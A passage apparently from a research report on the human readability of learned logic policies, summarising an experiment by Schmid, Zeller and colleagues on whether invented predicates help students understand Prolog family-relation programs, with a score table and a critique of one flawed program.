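EXPIL's vocabulary has similar gaps. It has no predicate for speed, so nobody can restrict jumping to enemies that are approaching. The 3Fishes policy seems to use only directions and no distances, so a person would have to add distance ranges before they could make the fish dodge only nearby enemies. Even perfect names for the existing predicates would not solve either problem.

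### How invented predicates affect human readers

In *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017) tested how well people understand logic programs about family relations, with and without an invented predicate. Each program defined a predicate `p`, which meant grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor. Some versions also contained an invented predicate `p1`, meaning "parent", which shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three.

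The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether `p` holds for two particular people, and suggested a meaningful name for `p`. The researchers varied two things besides the invented predicate. Half the design used familiar names such as `mother` and `father`, and the other half used `q1` and `q2` with an abstract tree. Some participants had to name `p` before answering the questions, and others afterwards.

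The invented predicate made no consistent difference. The clearest sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program. Participants scored about 1.6 points higher with the predicate, but only if the other names were also meaningless and participants answered the questions before naming the predicate. This result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is weak evidence that an invented predicate helps when it makes a program much shorter.

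Familiar names had a somewhat clearer effect, raising the score by about 1.6 points for grandfather (p = 0.03) and by 1.1 for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). Schmid and colleagues report no significant effect for the other two programs.

The largest differences were between participants who found the right name for `p` and those who did not. The table gives average scores out of seven.

| Program | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
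|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

The difference in scores between participants who gave a correct name and those who gave a wrong one was significant for every program (p < 0.001). This doesn't show that naming a predicate improves understanding, because people who already understand a program can name it more easily. Participants who had to think of a name first did not generally score higher, which supports that explanation. The experiment also didn't test the effect of renaming an invented predicate, because `p1` never had a meaningful name.

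People found it hard to choose a name even for these short programs. Across the four programs, 126 of the 312 answers (40 per cent) were wrong. People often chose a name that was too specific, such as "grandson" for the grandparent relation, or too general, such as "related" for ancestor.

Some of the errors may come from a mistake in the material, because the two versions of the grandfather program are not equivalent as printed. The version without `p1` defines X as the father of one of Y's parents. The version with `p1` has the rule `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)`, where `p1` again means "parent". X can therefore be the father or the mother of Y's father, so this program defines a grandparent on the father's side. If participants saw this version, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it, and the program's results would be hard to interpret. The grandfather program had the most wrong names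 of the four, 46 out of 78.

Experience with logic also mattered. In a pilot study of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in logic, 13 answered every question correctly, and most could name the programs whether or not the other names were familiar. An invented predicate may therefore be a serious obstacle for someone who has to correct an agent without that training, even if it is only a minor inconvenience for an expert.

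The study covers only concepts that everyone already knows, and nobody had to change a program. `InvP1` resembles those concepts, because "at jumping distance" describes it naturally. A short name would not help much with `pred1` in the stacking policy, because its two conditions are unrelated. Unfolding `pred1` helps more, because the reader can then see which block each condition applies to and change one condition without affecting the other.
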